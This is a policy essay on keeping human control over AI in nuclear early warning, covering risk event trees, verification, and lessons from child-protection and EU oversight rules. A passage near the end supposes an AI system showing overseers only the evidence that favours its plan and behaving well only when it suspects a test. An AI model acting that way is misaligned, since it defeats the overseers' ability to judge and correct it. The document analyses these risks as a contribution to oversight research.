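With a 15-minute missile flight, Blair's steps leave the president no time to deliberate, so there is no room for a check that delays the warning. The captain avoided this problem because her warning went out on schedule with a mark attached, and she could have kept checking while staff assembled the conference. An officer still needs some minimum amount of time, and a better display will not give her much control if she has only ten seconds. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on emergency medicine, cites studies in which people followed AI less blindly when they had enough time after seeing its advice.

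Officers may also doubt true warnings. Festor's physicians stopped 29 percent of the safe recommendations, which would be a serious error rate if each one were a real attack. But marking a warning as doubtful does not veto it, and the mark's effect should depend on how strong the other evidence is. Suppose warning officers marked 83 percent of false alarms and 29 percent of real ones as doubtful. For the single sensor in the earlier example, an alarm would have about a 3 percent chance of being real with a mark and a 29 percent chance without one. For two independent sensors, even a marked alarm would be real 99.97 percent of the time.

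These are physicians' error rates applied to invented sensors, but they show that a leader should let an officer's doubt count against a weak warning without dismissing a strong one because of it. A frightened leader might use any doubt as an excuse to do nothing, though for a country with submarines at sea, that is usually a safer mistake than launching on a false warning.

An adversary could try to create doubt. If it knew that officers dismissed stationary fires, it could light fires near its missile fields for weeks and then launch from among them. It could also imitate the signs of a faulty sensor. Agahi suggests using AI to recognize such faults, but an attacker might learn to fool that software too. Governments can make such deception harder by keeping their lists of harmless causes secret and by requiring officers to have more than one kind of evidence for doubting a warning. The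 captain had both stationary heat sources and empty radar data, and a real missile would have had to defeat both checks. A system that nobody questions is also vulnerable, because someone who wanted to start a war could feed it a convincing false attack.

### What to challenge before an alert

During an alert, the captain can question whether these plumes are missiles, but she cannot usefully question whether engineers trained the model on realistic attacks, whether the alarm threshold is too low, or whether her two screens depend on the same software. People have to settle those questions in peacetime, when they can still correct a wrong answer.

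Peacetime reviews should also check whether warning models are slowly getting worse. Few of Schlicker's physicians noticed when a system was failing, so the researchers suggest leaving more of the monitoring to the organizations that build and use such systems, which can compare results across many cases. In a nuclear force, a separate team could track how often a warning model reacts to fires, test launches and space launches, and tell officers when the model's behavior changes.

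Exercises could provide some of the practice that Li and Steyvers's participants had. Trainers could include unannounced false warnings, reveal afterward which warnings were false, and vary the causes so that officers do not just memorize one. They would need to choose the proportion of false warnings carefully, because a crew that sees the model fail in half of its exercises may learn to doubt it too much. Higgins recommends using several algorithms trained on different data and keeping the warning system able to work without AI. Crews would also need to practice working without AI so that they do not have to try it for the first time when the software fails.

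Exercises also show officers what happens to people who speak up. Petrov's reprimand set a discouraging example. A written rule protecting officers who question a warning would have to cover those whose honest, reasoned doubts turn out to be wrong, since those who are right need it less. Reviewers could judge the doubt by what was on the screen at the time. Commanders could make the rule believable by applying it in exercises, where an officer who wrongly doubts a simulated attack should have the mistake explained and keep the job.

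## Human control as a testable requirement

If trainers recorded how often crews caught the false warnings in their exercises, a government could set a pass mark and test whether its crews met it. Most current promises about human control include no such testable standard. In a June 2026 memorandum, the White House told the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it reliable, steerable, controllable and accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026). Someone still has to define what a system must do to count as controllable.

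A government could make the requirement concrete by specifying what people must do at specific stages, or by setting a safety result that the whole system must achieve and letting designers decide how.

### Prescribed steps and required results

In the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), Michael Klare and Xiaodong Liang propose that nuclear powers separate early-warning systems from the systems that authorize a launch, and require a person to carry the output of one to the other. An inspector could test this by tracing the data links. The arrangement would fail if a warning could reach the launch system without passing through a person.

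This rule would stop a faulty warning program from starting a launch by itself, but the person between the program and the launch might still be unable to judge the warning. The aide who read out the 97 percent figure would satisfy the rule. A stricter rule could require two officers to examine the raw sensor data before they see the confidence report, and let either of them mark the warning as doubtful. Supervisors could check the computer logs to see whether both officers had opened the data, but the logs would not show whether they had thought about it.

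Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, prefer requiring a result to imposing a fixed rule such as keeping a human in the loop. They argue that such a rule creates a false sense of security, because a state can follow it and still run a high risk of an accident. Fixed rules also go out of date as technology changes. Saltini and Pan want states to agree that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, and then to set measurable limits, such as keeping the chance of an accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000 a year.

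The idea comes from the regulation of American nuclear reactors. Regulators originally prescribed safety features, such as backup systems, without explicitly considering how likely each accident was. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated those probabilities with methods such as event trees, which follow a fault through each safeguard that might stop it. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. The commission explains this approach with a skydiving example: the regulator requires the parachute to open above 5,000 feet but accepts either a rip cord or an automatic device.

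This flexibility would suit nuclear-armed states, whose forces and technology differ. The suggested limit is ten times stricter than the 1986 benchmark. If an accidental launch led to a war that killed 100 million people, a country that exactly met the limit would still cause an average of ten deaths a year. If all nine nuclear-armed states exactly met it, the chance of at least one accidental launch would be about 1 in 1.1 million a year.

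### An event tree with numbers

Saltini and Pan describe an event tree that starts when an AI system reports a threat that doesn't exist. Other systems may correct the error automatically, or officers may catch it by checking the source data. If both safeguards fail, the false report becomes the basis for strike recommendations. Saltini and Pan give no probabilities, so the example below uses invented numbers. It also adds the leader as a final check.

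Let n be the number of false threat reports a year. Let a, o and l be the chances that automatic correction, the officers and the leader fail to stop a false report that has reached them. The expected number of accidental launches a year, which for such small numbers is almost the same as the yearly chance of one, is then:

L = n × a × o × l

Suppose there are 10 false reports a year, automatic correction misses 1 in 1,000, the officers miss 1 in 100 of those that reach them, and the leader misses 1 in 100 of those the officers miss. L is then 1 in 1,000,000 a year, ten times the limit.

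But the leader sees only the false reports that have already fooled the officers. These tend to be the most convincing ones, and the officers' approval makes them more convincing. If the leader accepts half of them, the chance of an accidental launch rises to 1 in 20,000 a year, or 500 times the limit.

| Arrangement (illustrative) | False reports a year | Automatic correction fails | Officers fail | Leader fails | Chance of accidental launch per year |
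|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each check works independently | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Leader relies on the officers | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| The same, with a more accurate model | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Officers and leader both rely on the software | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 400 |

The risk in the third row is still five times that in the first, although the model makes only a tenth as many errors. A more accurate model could therefore increase the risk if it led its users to stop questioning its output.

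A full assessment would also have to add the risks from other starting points, such as a cyberattack or a training tape loaded into the wrong computer. If the total exceeded the limit, Saltini and Pan say the government should remove a risky use of AI or strengthen a safeguard.

### Why the risk is hard to measure

Reactor engineers can count how often pumps and valves fail because they have many of them in constant use. There is no comparable data for accidental nuclear launches. None is known to have happened in about 80 years, but by the rule of thumb used earlier for warning models, that record alone rules out only a yearly chance above about 1 in 27. Demonstrating a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000,000 in the same way would take 30 million years without an accidental launch.

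Analysts have to estimate each branch of the tree separately, and the estimates get weaker toward the end. Engineers could feed 3,000 simulated false reports into the automatic correction system. If it caught them all, they could be about 95 percent confident that it missed no more than 1 in 1,000 reports of that kind. Showing with the same confidence that officers miss no more than 1 in 100 would take about 300 realistic tests without a failure, though many crews could share the tests.

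No president will take 300 tests, and a president who took even one would know it was an exercise. A president who joined one exercise a year for four years, and rejected the false warning each time, would have shown with 95 percent confidence only that their failure rate was below about 53 percent. Four exercises are too few to distinguish a leader who fails to reject 1 false warning in 100 from one who fails to reject half, which is the difference between the first two rows of the table.

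Even the easier inputs could be badly wrong. With the invented numbers, officers would see one false report a century, but during the Cold War they held dozens of conferences a year about possible attacks. Many of those conferences, though, began with real events.

Saltini and Pan acknowledge that event trees and similar methods are limited in assessing human error, organizations and safety culture, and that states may find it impossible to quantify the risk with confidence. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile, because it would show that a promise of human control is not enough. Event trees are probably most useful for comparing two designs, since analysts can see which assumption makes one look safer. A government's claim to have met the risk limit would deserve much less trust than such a comparison.

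### What other proposals would test

Herbert Lin rejects a single measure of risk. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* he offers governments five principles:

- Humans remain the most important element in nuclear command and control.
- The risks of AI depend on a country's whole nuclear posture, including its weapons and plans.
- Acceptable international limits on AI in this field are very unlikely, because countries could not verify them.
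- Countries can reduce the risks from their own use of AI.
- AI can sometimes strengthen human control, for example by recognizing who may have access to a weapon.

The principle about posture affects the event tree because the same false report is more dangerous in a country that plans to launch vulnerable missiles on warning than in one whose leader can wait.

Lin lists six conditions that make a country's own AI applications less risky. The table applies them to software that predicts when missile parts will fail and to a model that helps officers assess an attack warning.

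| Condition | Predicting part failures | Assessing an attack warning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have minor consequences | Usually | No |
| Companies are pursuing something similar | Yes | No close equivalent |
| People have time to review the output | Usually | Minutes at most |
| People can compare the output with the truth | Yes, by inspecting the part | For false alarms, but not for a large attack |
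| The rest of the system works without the AI | Yes, if technicians keep a regular schedule | Only if officers keep the raw data and older software |
| Someone can prevent the worst result of a failure | Yes | Only before launch |

Lin argues that these conditions have no common scale, so policymakers should look at how many an application meets. A simple count avoids false precision but could also mislead. A warning model that met every condition except the one about consequences would score five out of six, but its mistakes could still start a war. A government could instead require the other five conditions whenever a mistake would be catastrophic.

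The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a June 2025 memo, proposes more specific tests. Evaluators would measure how often a model invents information when given data like that it would handle in service. They would observe operators using the model while tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulate attacks on both the model and its operators. The results could supply some of the missing numbers in an event tree.

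The memo would make the Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command responsible for carrying out the assessments. Strategic Command knows the work best, but it would be judging systems it wants to use.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a February roundtable of more than 60 people from government, industry and research. Participants described AI models as "spiky," meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, which makes a general safety certificate hard to issue. They favored testing the people and the software together. To prevent "function creep," the federation also suggested requiring new tests and new authorization before a tool approved for support work is used in a more sensitive role. Without such a rule, a program bought to sort satellite images for analysts could gradually become part of the evidence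 for an attack warning.

Isabelle Williams calls for a broader examination, known as a fail-safe review, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026). Independent reviewers regularly examine how well a nuclear force and the systems around it guard against accidental, mistaken or unauthorized launches. Su and colleagues cite a 2022 US review and recommend that any future review cover AI model failures and information security threats.

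Williams warns that earlier reviewers may have relied on assumptions that no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment stays central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately. Independent reviewers could examine all three by inserting false missile tracks into a copy of the warning system and following each track until somebody stopped it. They would also have less reason than Strategic Command to approve a system that the command wanted.

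The review would have to extend beyond nuclear systems, because a test limited to NC3 would miss errors that start elsewhere, such as the false report about the Chinese ship. Shanahan repeated his warning about such indirect effects in a September speech, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026).

Shanahan also hoped that the next meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would begin to turn the 2024 US-Chinese statement into concrete measures. In *AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Today, November 2026), Darryl Scarborough similarly argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, a joint project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, is meant to produce a set of possible safeguards and assess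 them in tabletop exercises. The exercises could reveal impractical rules before any government adopts them, though officers in an exercise face less pressure than a crew on duty.

### What a rival could check

In past arms control, satellites could observe missile silos, submarines under construction and missile tests, but they cannot show what software runs inside a command post. Lin argues that inspectors on site would have to see the code actually running on a computer, and that a determined government could easily disguise the code's purpose. The government could also change the software after the inspectors left. Full access would expose the warning system's thresholds and blind spots, which an attacker could exploit. Lin concludes that limits on AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable."

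A rule about human behavior would also be hard to verify, because a rival cannot see whether an officer studied the footage or just pressed "confirm." Saltini and Pan think that states could agree on broad safety goals more easily than on rigid rules that nobody could verify. They may be right, but a numerical limit would be no easier to verify, because the calculation depends on secret failure rates. A rival would have to trust both the numbers and the people who chose them.

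Other countries can, however, observe some of what determines human control. Lin points out that a country that gave up its silo-based missiles would not need to launch on warning, and satellites could confirm that the silos were gone. Su and colleagues suggest agreements on behavior, modeled on the 1972 and 1989 US-Soviet agreements on incidents at sea and dangerous military activities. Rivals could, for instance, agree on how autonomous vessels should behave near each other's submarines, and each side would have some chance of noticing a violation.

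Besides listing the functions that require a person, governments could safely declare whether they have completed an independent fail-safe review and when the next one is due. A declaration alone would prove nothing, but a specific one would be riskier to fake than a general promise because more officials would know it was false.

They could also exchange test methods. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that standards and testing practices for commercial AI are already partly public, so governments could refer to them in an agreement more easily than to classified programs. Two rivals might each promise to include unannounced false warnings in their exercises without having to share the results. Perry World House also doubts that AI is changing too fast for agreements to be useful, since militaries take years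 to absorb new technology.

The most thorough checks will probably remain domestic. Inspectors with security clearances can read code, logs and exercise results without revealing them to an adversary. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that Congress use oversight and reporting requirements. A rival would still have to decide whether to believe the inspectors.

### Could a target remove the human?

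In the skydiving example, the regulator does not care whether a person or a device opens the parachute. A government could apply the same reasoning to its warning officers. Suppose it replaced officers who missed 1 false report in 100 with software that missed 1 in 1,000, and the software's errors were unrelated to those of the other checks. In the first row of the event tree, the chance of an accidental launch would fall from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000,000, which would bring the force exactly to the limit.

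The limit also covers only accidental launches. A force that could never launch would meet it, so a government would probably add a second target for carrying out genuine orders. Under that target, an officer's hesitation would count as a fault. An accurate machine that never refused an order would do well on both, but accuracy does not make a launch lawful or legitimate, or make anyone answerable for it.

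An accident target would also not measure protection against deliberate misuse. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, warns that replacing people with AI throughout a military could let one hack, one insider staging a coup or one misaligned system take control of much of its force. Officers today can refuse orders, at least in narrow circumstances. Torges notes that commanders often resist such safeguards because they limit commanders' own power.

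Saltini and Pan argue that the safety outcome is what matters, whether or not humans are in the loop. They do not propose dropping human control. They want the United States and China to build on their existing promise, and they point out that reactor regulators kept some fixed rules and several layers of safeguards. But someone who wanted to automate a launch decision could cite the argument about outcomes and leave out the rest.

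Governments can also loosen a numerical limit. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) describes initiatives to weaken long-established nuclear safety practices, including acceptable risks and thresholds, so that developers can build nuclear facilities faster. If political pressure can change the limits for reactors, which Saltini and Pan used as their model, it could more easily change a secret limit for launch systems.

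A government could guard against this by fixing some human roles in advance and applying the numerical target to the rest of the system. It might require people to assess the attack, choose the response and give the order, and then test how well they do it. Designers could use any technology to improve the result, but they could not meet the target by removing those people.

This rule could eventually allow some human errors that a machine would avoid. That is easier to accept for the final order, which needs a person for reasons other than accuracy, than for filtering noise from a radar signal. If realistic tests showed that software filtered the signal better than a technician, and officers could still see the unfiltered data, the government should let the software do it.

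## Lessons for human oversight of advanced AI

A government that reserves some jobs for people still has to ask whether those people can do them. The same problem arises wherever a person can veto the recommendations of a system that has more information, works faster and supplies the evidence for them. Managers who approve an AI agent's work and social workers who see a computer's risk score are both in this position. Launch authority is an extreme case because the decision may take minutes and nobody can reverse it.

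### Five conditions for real oversight

A person with a veto needs five things to use it well:

- Authority: they can stop the action.
- Independent information: they can see evidence that the system under review has not selected or processed.
- Time: they can examine that evidence before they have to decide.
- A workable alternative: they can refuse without causing a disaster.
- Freedom to refuse: an honest refusal will not cost them their job.

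Meeting one condition well cannot make up for failing another. The president in the border war, for example, had full authority, but nothing she saw gave her a reason to use it.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes from earlier research a similar list of what an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize a risk, control over their own conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. The last two concern the person more than the arrangement, and the officers who fell asleep at Minot show why both matter. But even an alert, conscientious officer can do little with ten seconds and one processed picture.

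No single person in the American nuclear system meets all five conditions in a fast attack. The president has the authority but little independent information or time. Warning officers are closer to the evidence but do not decide whether to launch, and launch crews have neither the evidence nor the freedom to refuse. Whether waiting is a workable alternative depends largely on how many of the country's weapons would survive an attack.

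### A child-protection hotline

Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, software has used government records to give most cases a risk score from 1 to 20. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a period when a technical fault made some scores wrong. Some database queries, for example, returned zero when they should have found a record.

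Staff made up for many of these errors. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60 percent of those whose risk the software had understated to investigators, but only about 30 percent of the rest. Investigators found grounds to offer services in more than half of the understated cases they investigated, compared with 15 percent of the others. These findings are a useful check on the staff's judgment because investigators never see the score, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Predictive Risk Algorithms* (2024).

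Staff had more trouble with scores that were too high. The software marked the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to override a marking. They overrode 43 percent of the mistaken markings, only somewhat more than the 34 percent they overrode overall.

| Condition | US president after a missile warning | Allegheny hotline staff |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Met: the president alone decides | Mostly met: overriding the highest scores takes a supervisor's approval |
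| Independent information | Weak: the president hears a summary and relies on officers to check the sensors | Met: staff have the phone call and can look up the family's records |
| Time | Not met in a fast attack, but often met in a slow crisis | Mostly met: staff can check records, though the county makes more than 80 of these decisions a day |
| Workable alternative | Met if enough weapons would survive an attack | Met: opening and declining an investigation are both routine |
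| Freedom to refuse | Met for the president, but not for launch crews | Partly met: overrides are common, but some staff felt pressure to follow the score |

De-Arteaga and colleagues credit the staff's access to the original records, the time they had to inspect them, and their experience of doing the job before the software arrived. The researchers could not test these explanations separately, and they wondered whether people hired later would do as well. The same doubt would apply to a warning crew that had always worked with an AI model.

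Understanding the software seems to have mattered less. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites later interviews in which staff did not know what data went into the score or how the software weighed it. One county's experience is not proof, but it suggests that a separate source of evidence can be more useful than an explanation of how the software works.

A randomized trial in Colorado gives stronger evidence that people and software can work well together. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied 4,681 referrals to teams of about five child-protection workers, who had minutes to decide on each one. For a random selection of families, the teams could consult a risk score. Children in those families later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about as many families as before.

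The trial tested the effect of giving staff software. It could not directly test the effect of adding human oversight to software, because legal and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the software decided alone. Grimon and Mills nevertheless estimate that the teams also did better than the software would have done by itself. The trial also shows that a few minutes can be enough when the evidence is at hand and several people discuss it.

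People who have the authority to overrule a program can still do so very rarely. Spanish police can overrule VioGén, a program that rates the risk of repeat domestic violence, but they accept its rating about 95 percent of the time, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Of 98 women whose killings a judicial review examined, 55 had been rated at negligible or low risk. These figures do not prove that officers approved ratings without thinking, since most of the ratings they accepted may have been reasonable and the review covered only cases that ended in a killing. Testing this would require comparing how often officers overruled good and bad ratings, as the Allegheny study did. Spain announced a major overhaul of the program in January 2025, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after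 criticism* (2025).

### Who takes the blame

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green argues that people usually cannot provide the protection these policies promise, because they follow the software's bad advice, override its good advice, and give more weight to whatever it emphasizes.

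Human oversight policies can make a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. They also let agencies praise the software when it works and blame its operator when it fails. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a bad investigation, even though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

This criticism also applies to nuclear pledges. When officials announce plans to use AI and promise to keep a human in the loop, the promise may reassure people who would otherwise ask whether the software is good enough. Green would require an agency to justify the software in writing, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval before using the software. Secrecy would prevent full public review of a warning system, but legislators with security clearances could review it.

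One part of Green's argument, that an agency should improve or stop using software that needs many human overrides, does not carry over to attack warning. Attacks are so rare that most alarms from even a good sensor may be false, as in the earlier single-sensor example, and frequent overrides would then show that people were doing their job.

The Colorado trial challenges Green's broader pessimism, as do the Allegheny overrides, which Green acknowledges. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) agree that badly designed oversight can create an "illusion of human control," but they think organizations can do better by dividing the work. Some people would check individual outputs, others watch for gradual changes in the system, and others enforce the rules. The researchers would judge the arrangement by whether it reduced harm rather than by whether a person was present.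 Their framework draws on research from several fields, but nobody has yet shown that organizations using it have fewer accidents.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with little control over a technology can take the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

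Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for an important water level, so operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged equipment that started the accident, but news coverage focused on the operators. A presidential commission also concluded that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

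A warning officer who approved a false attack report from a single processed display could end up in the same position. The analyst behind the false report about the Chinese ship in 2026 could too, since CNN's sources said the military had no common guidelines for catching such errors. The idea fits a president less well, because a president may be helpless during the alert but can order an independent radar check or a software review years before it.

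### What European law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act describes human oversight in more detail than a nuclear pledge does, although it exempts systems used only for military purposes. *Article 14* of the Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI to make effective human oversight possible. Overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate," to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output and stop the system safely.

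Article 14 therefore requires overseers to have authority and some understanding, but it does not explicitly require independent evidence, a minimum time to decide, or protection for someone who refuses. The stop procedure is a partial alternative because it must leave the system in a "safe state." For a nuclear force, that would normally mean not launching, though a government that expected to lose its weapons in a first strike might disagree.

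The strictest human oversight rule in the European Union's AI law covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. A nuclear version of this rule would have two officers separately check that a reported attack was real, whereas the two-person rule in a missile launch center has both officers check that an order is genuine.

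Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that Article 14 requires only that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, not that anyone reduce it. The article places this duty on the supplier, but the bias appears in the organization that uses the system and sets the workload. The duty is also hard to enforce, because it is often impossible to know what an unbiased person would have decided. They propose that technical standards refer to current research and hold both the supplier and the organization using the system responsible. A government could similarly make the contractor responsible for a warning display and the military command responsible for how much time officers have to read it.

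Nobody knows yet how well Article 14 will work. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for one group and to August 2028 for another, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a guide from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear launch decisions are too rare for people to learn from their mistakes. Allegheny County's child welfare hotline makes more than 20,000 screening decisions a year on weekdays alone, and researchers can compare many of them with what later happened to the children. Most uses of advanced AI are more like the hotline, so organizations can measure how often reviewers catch errors. The nuclear case is a better guide to rare decisions with catastrophic consequences, such as whether to let an AI system shut down a power grid.

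Warning software may mistake a fire for a missile, but it has no aims of its own and does not try to get the officer to agree. Gaube and colleagues note that AI systems that act on their own over many steps create new problems for oversight. If training had rewarded such a system for winning approval, it might learn to show its overseer only the evidence that favored its plan. The overseer would then need independent information even more than an officer in a warning center does.

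However, the border-war president had little real control even though no machine was trying to deceive her. That fits Keating's argument that the bigger risk may come from how people behave when they work with AI. An overseer could still lack enough time or a second source of information even if the system had good aims.

Advanced AI may also behave differently when it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute has found that a new Anthropic model often considered whether it was being evaluated, and Anthropic has said that such suspicion makes real-world behavior harder to predict. A conventional warning program will process a false missile track the same way in an exercise as in a real alert. An advanced system might recognize the exercise and behave well only then, so passing it would be weaker evidence of how the system would behave in a real alert.

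### What the nuclear record can prove

A more hopeful view is that nuclear forces have shown that layers of human checks can work. Vaddi, the former US official, told ChinaTalk that a stronger safety culture has made the false alarms and accidents of the Cold War much less likely, though not impossible. He pointed to warheads with less sensitive explosives and to the retirement of liquid-fueled missiles like the Titan II, one of which exploded in its silo. These are real improvements, but they do not help an officer decide whether a warning is true.

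The Cold War alarms are better evidence for human checks. American officers took very few of them past the first conference, and in June 1980 they recognized a false alert within minutes. They had independent information and could reject the alarm, in line with the five conditions.

The absence of an accidental launch proves much less. If the chance of an accidental launch were 1 in 100 a year, the chance of going 80 years without one would still be 45 percent. If it were 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance would be 92 percent. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now be only about 67 percent confident in the lower one. The record is also biased, because if a false alarm had caused a large nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study the record.

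False alarms have also tested the early checks much more than the later ones. By the time of the 1980 Senate investigation, no alarm had led to the conference that would have brought in the president. Officers' success in dismissing false alarms is therefore little evidence of how a president would respond to one that officers had believed.

Officers who have caught false alarms in the past might miss one after a software change, because the new software could remove the clues that exposed the 1980 error. Before letting officers rely on a new warning model, a government could run it alongside the existing software for several years and compare the two systems' false alarms.
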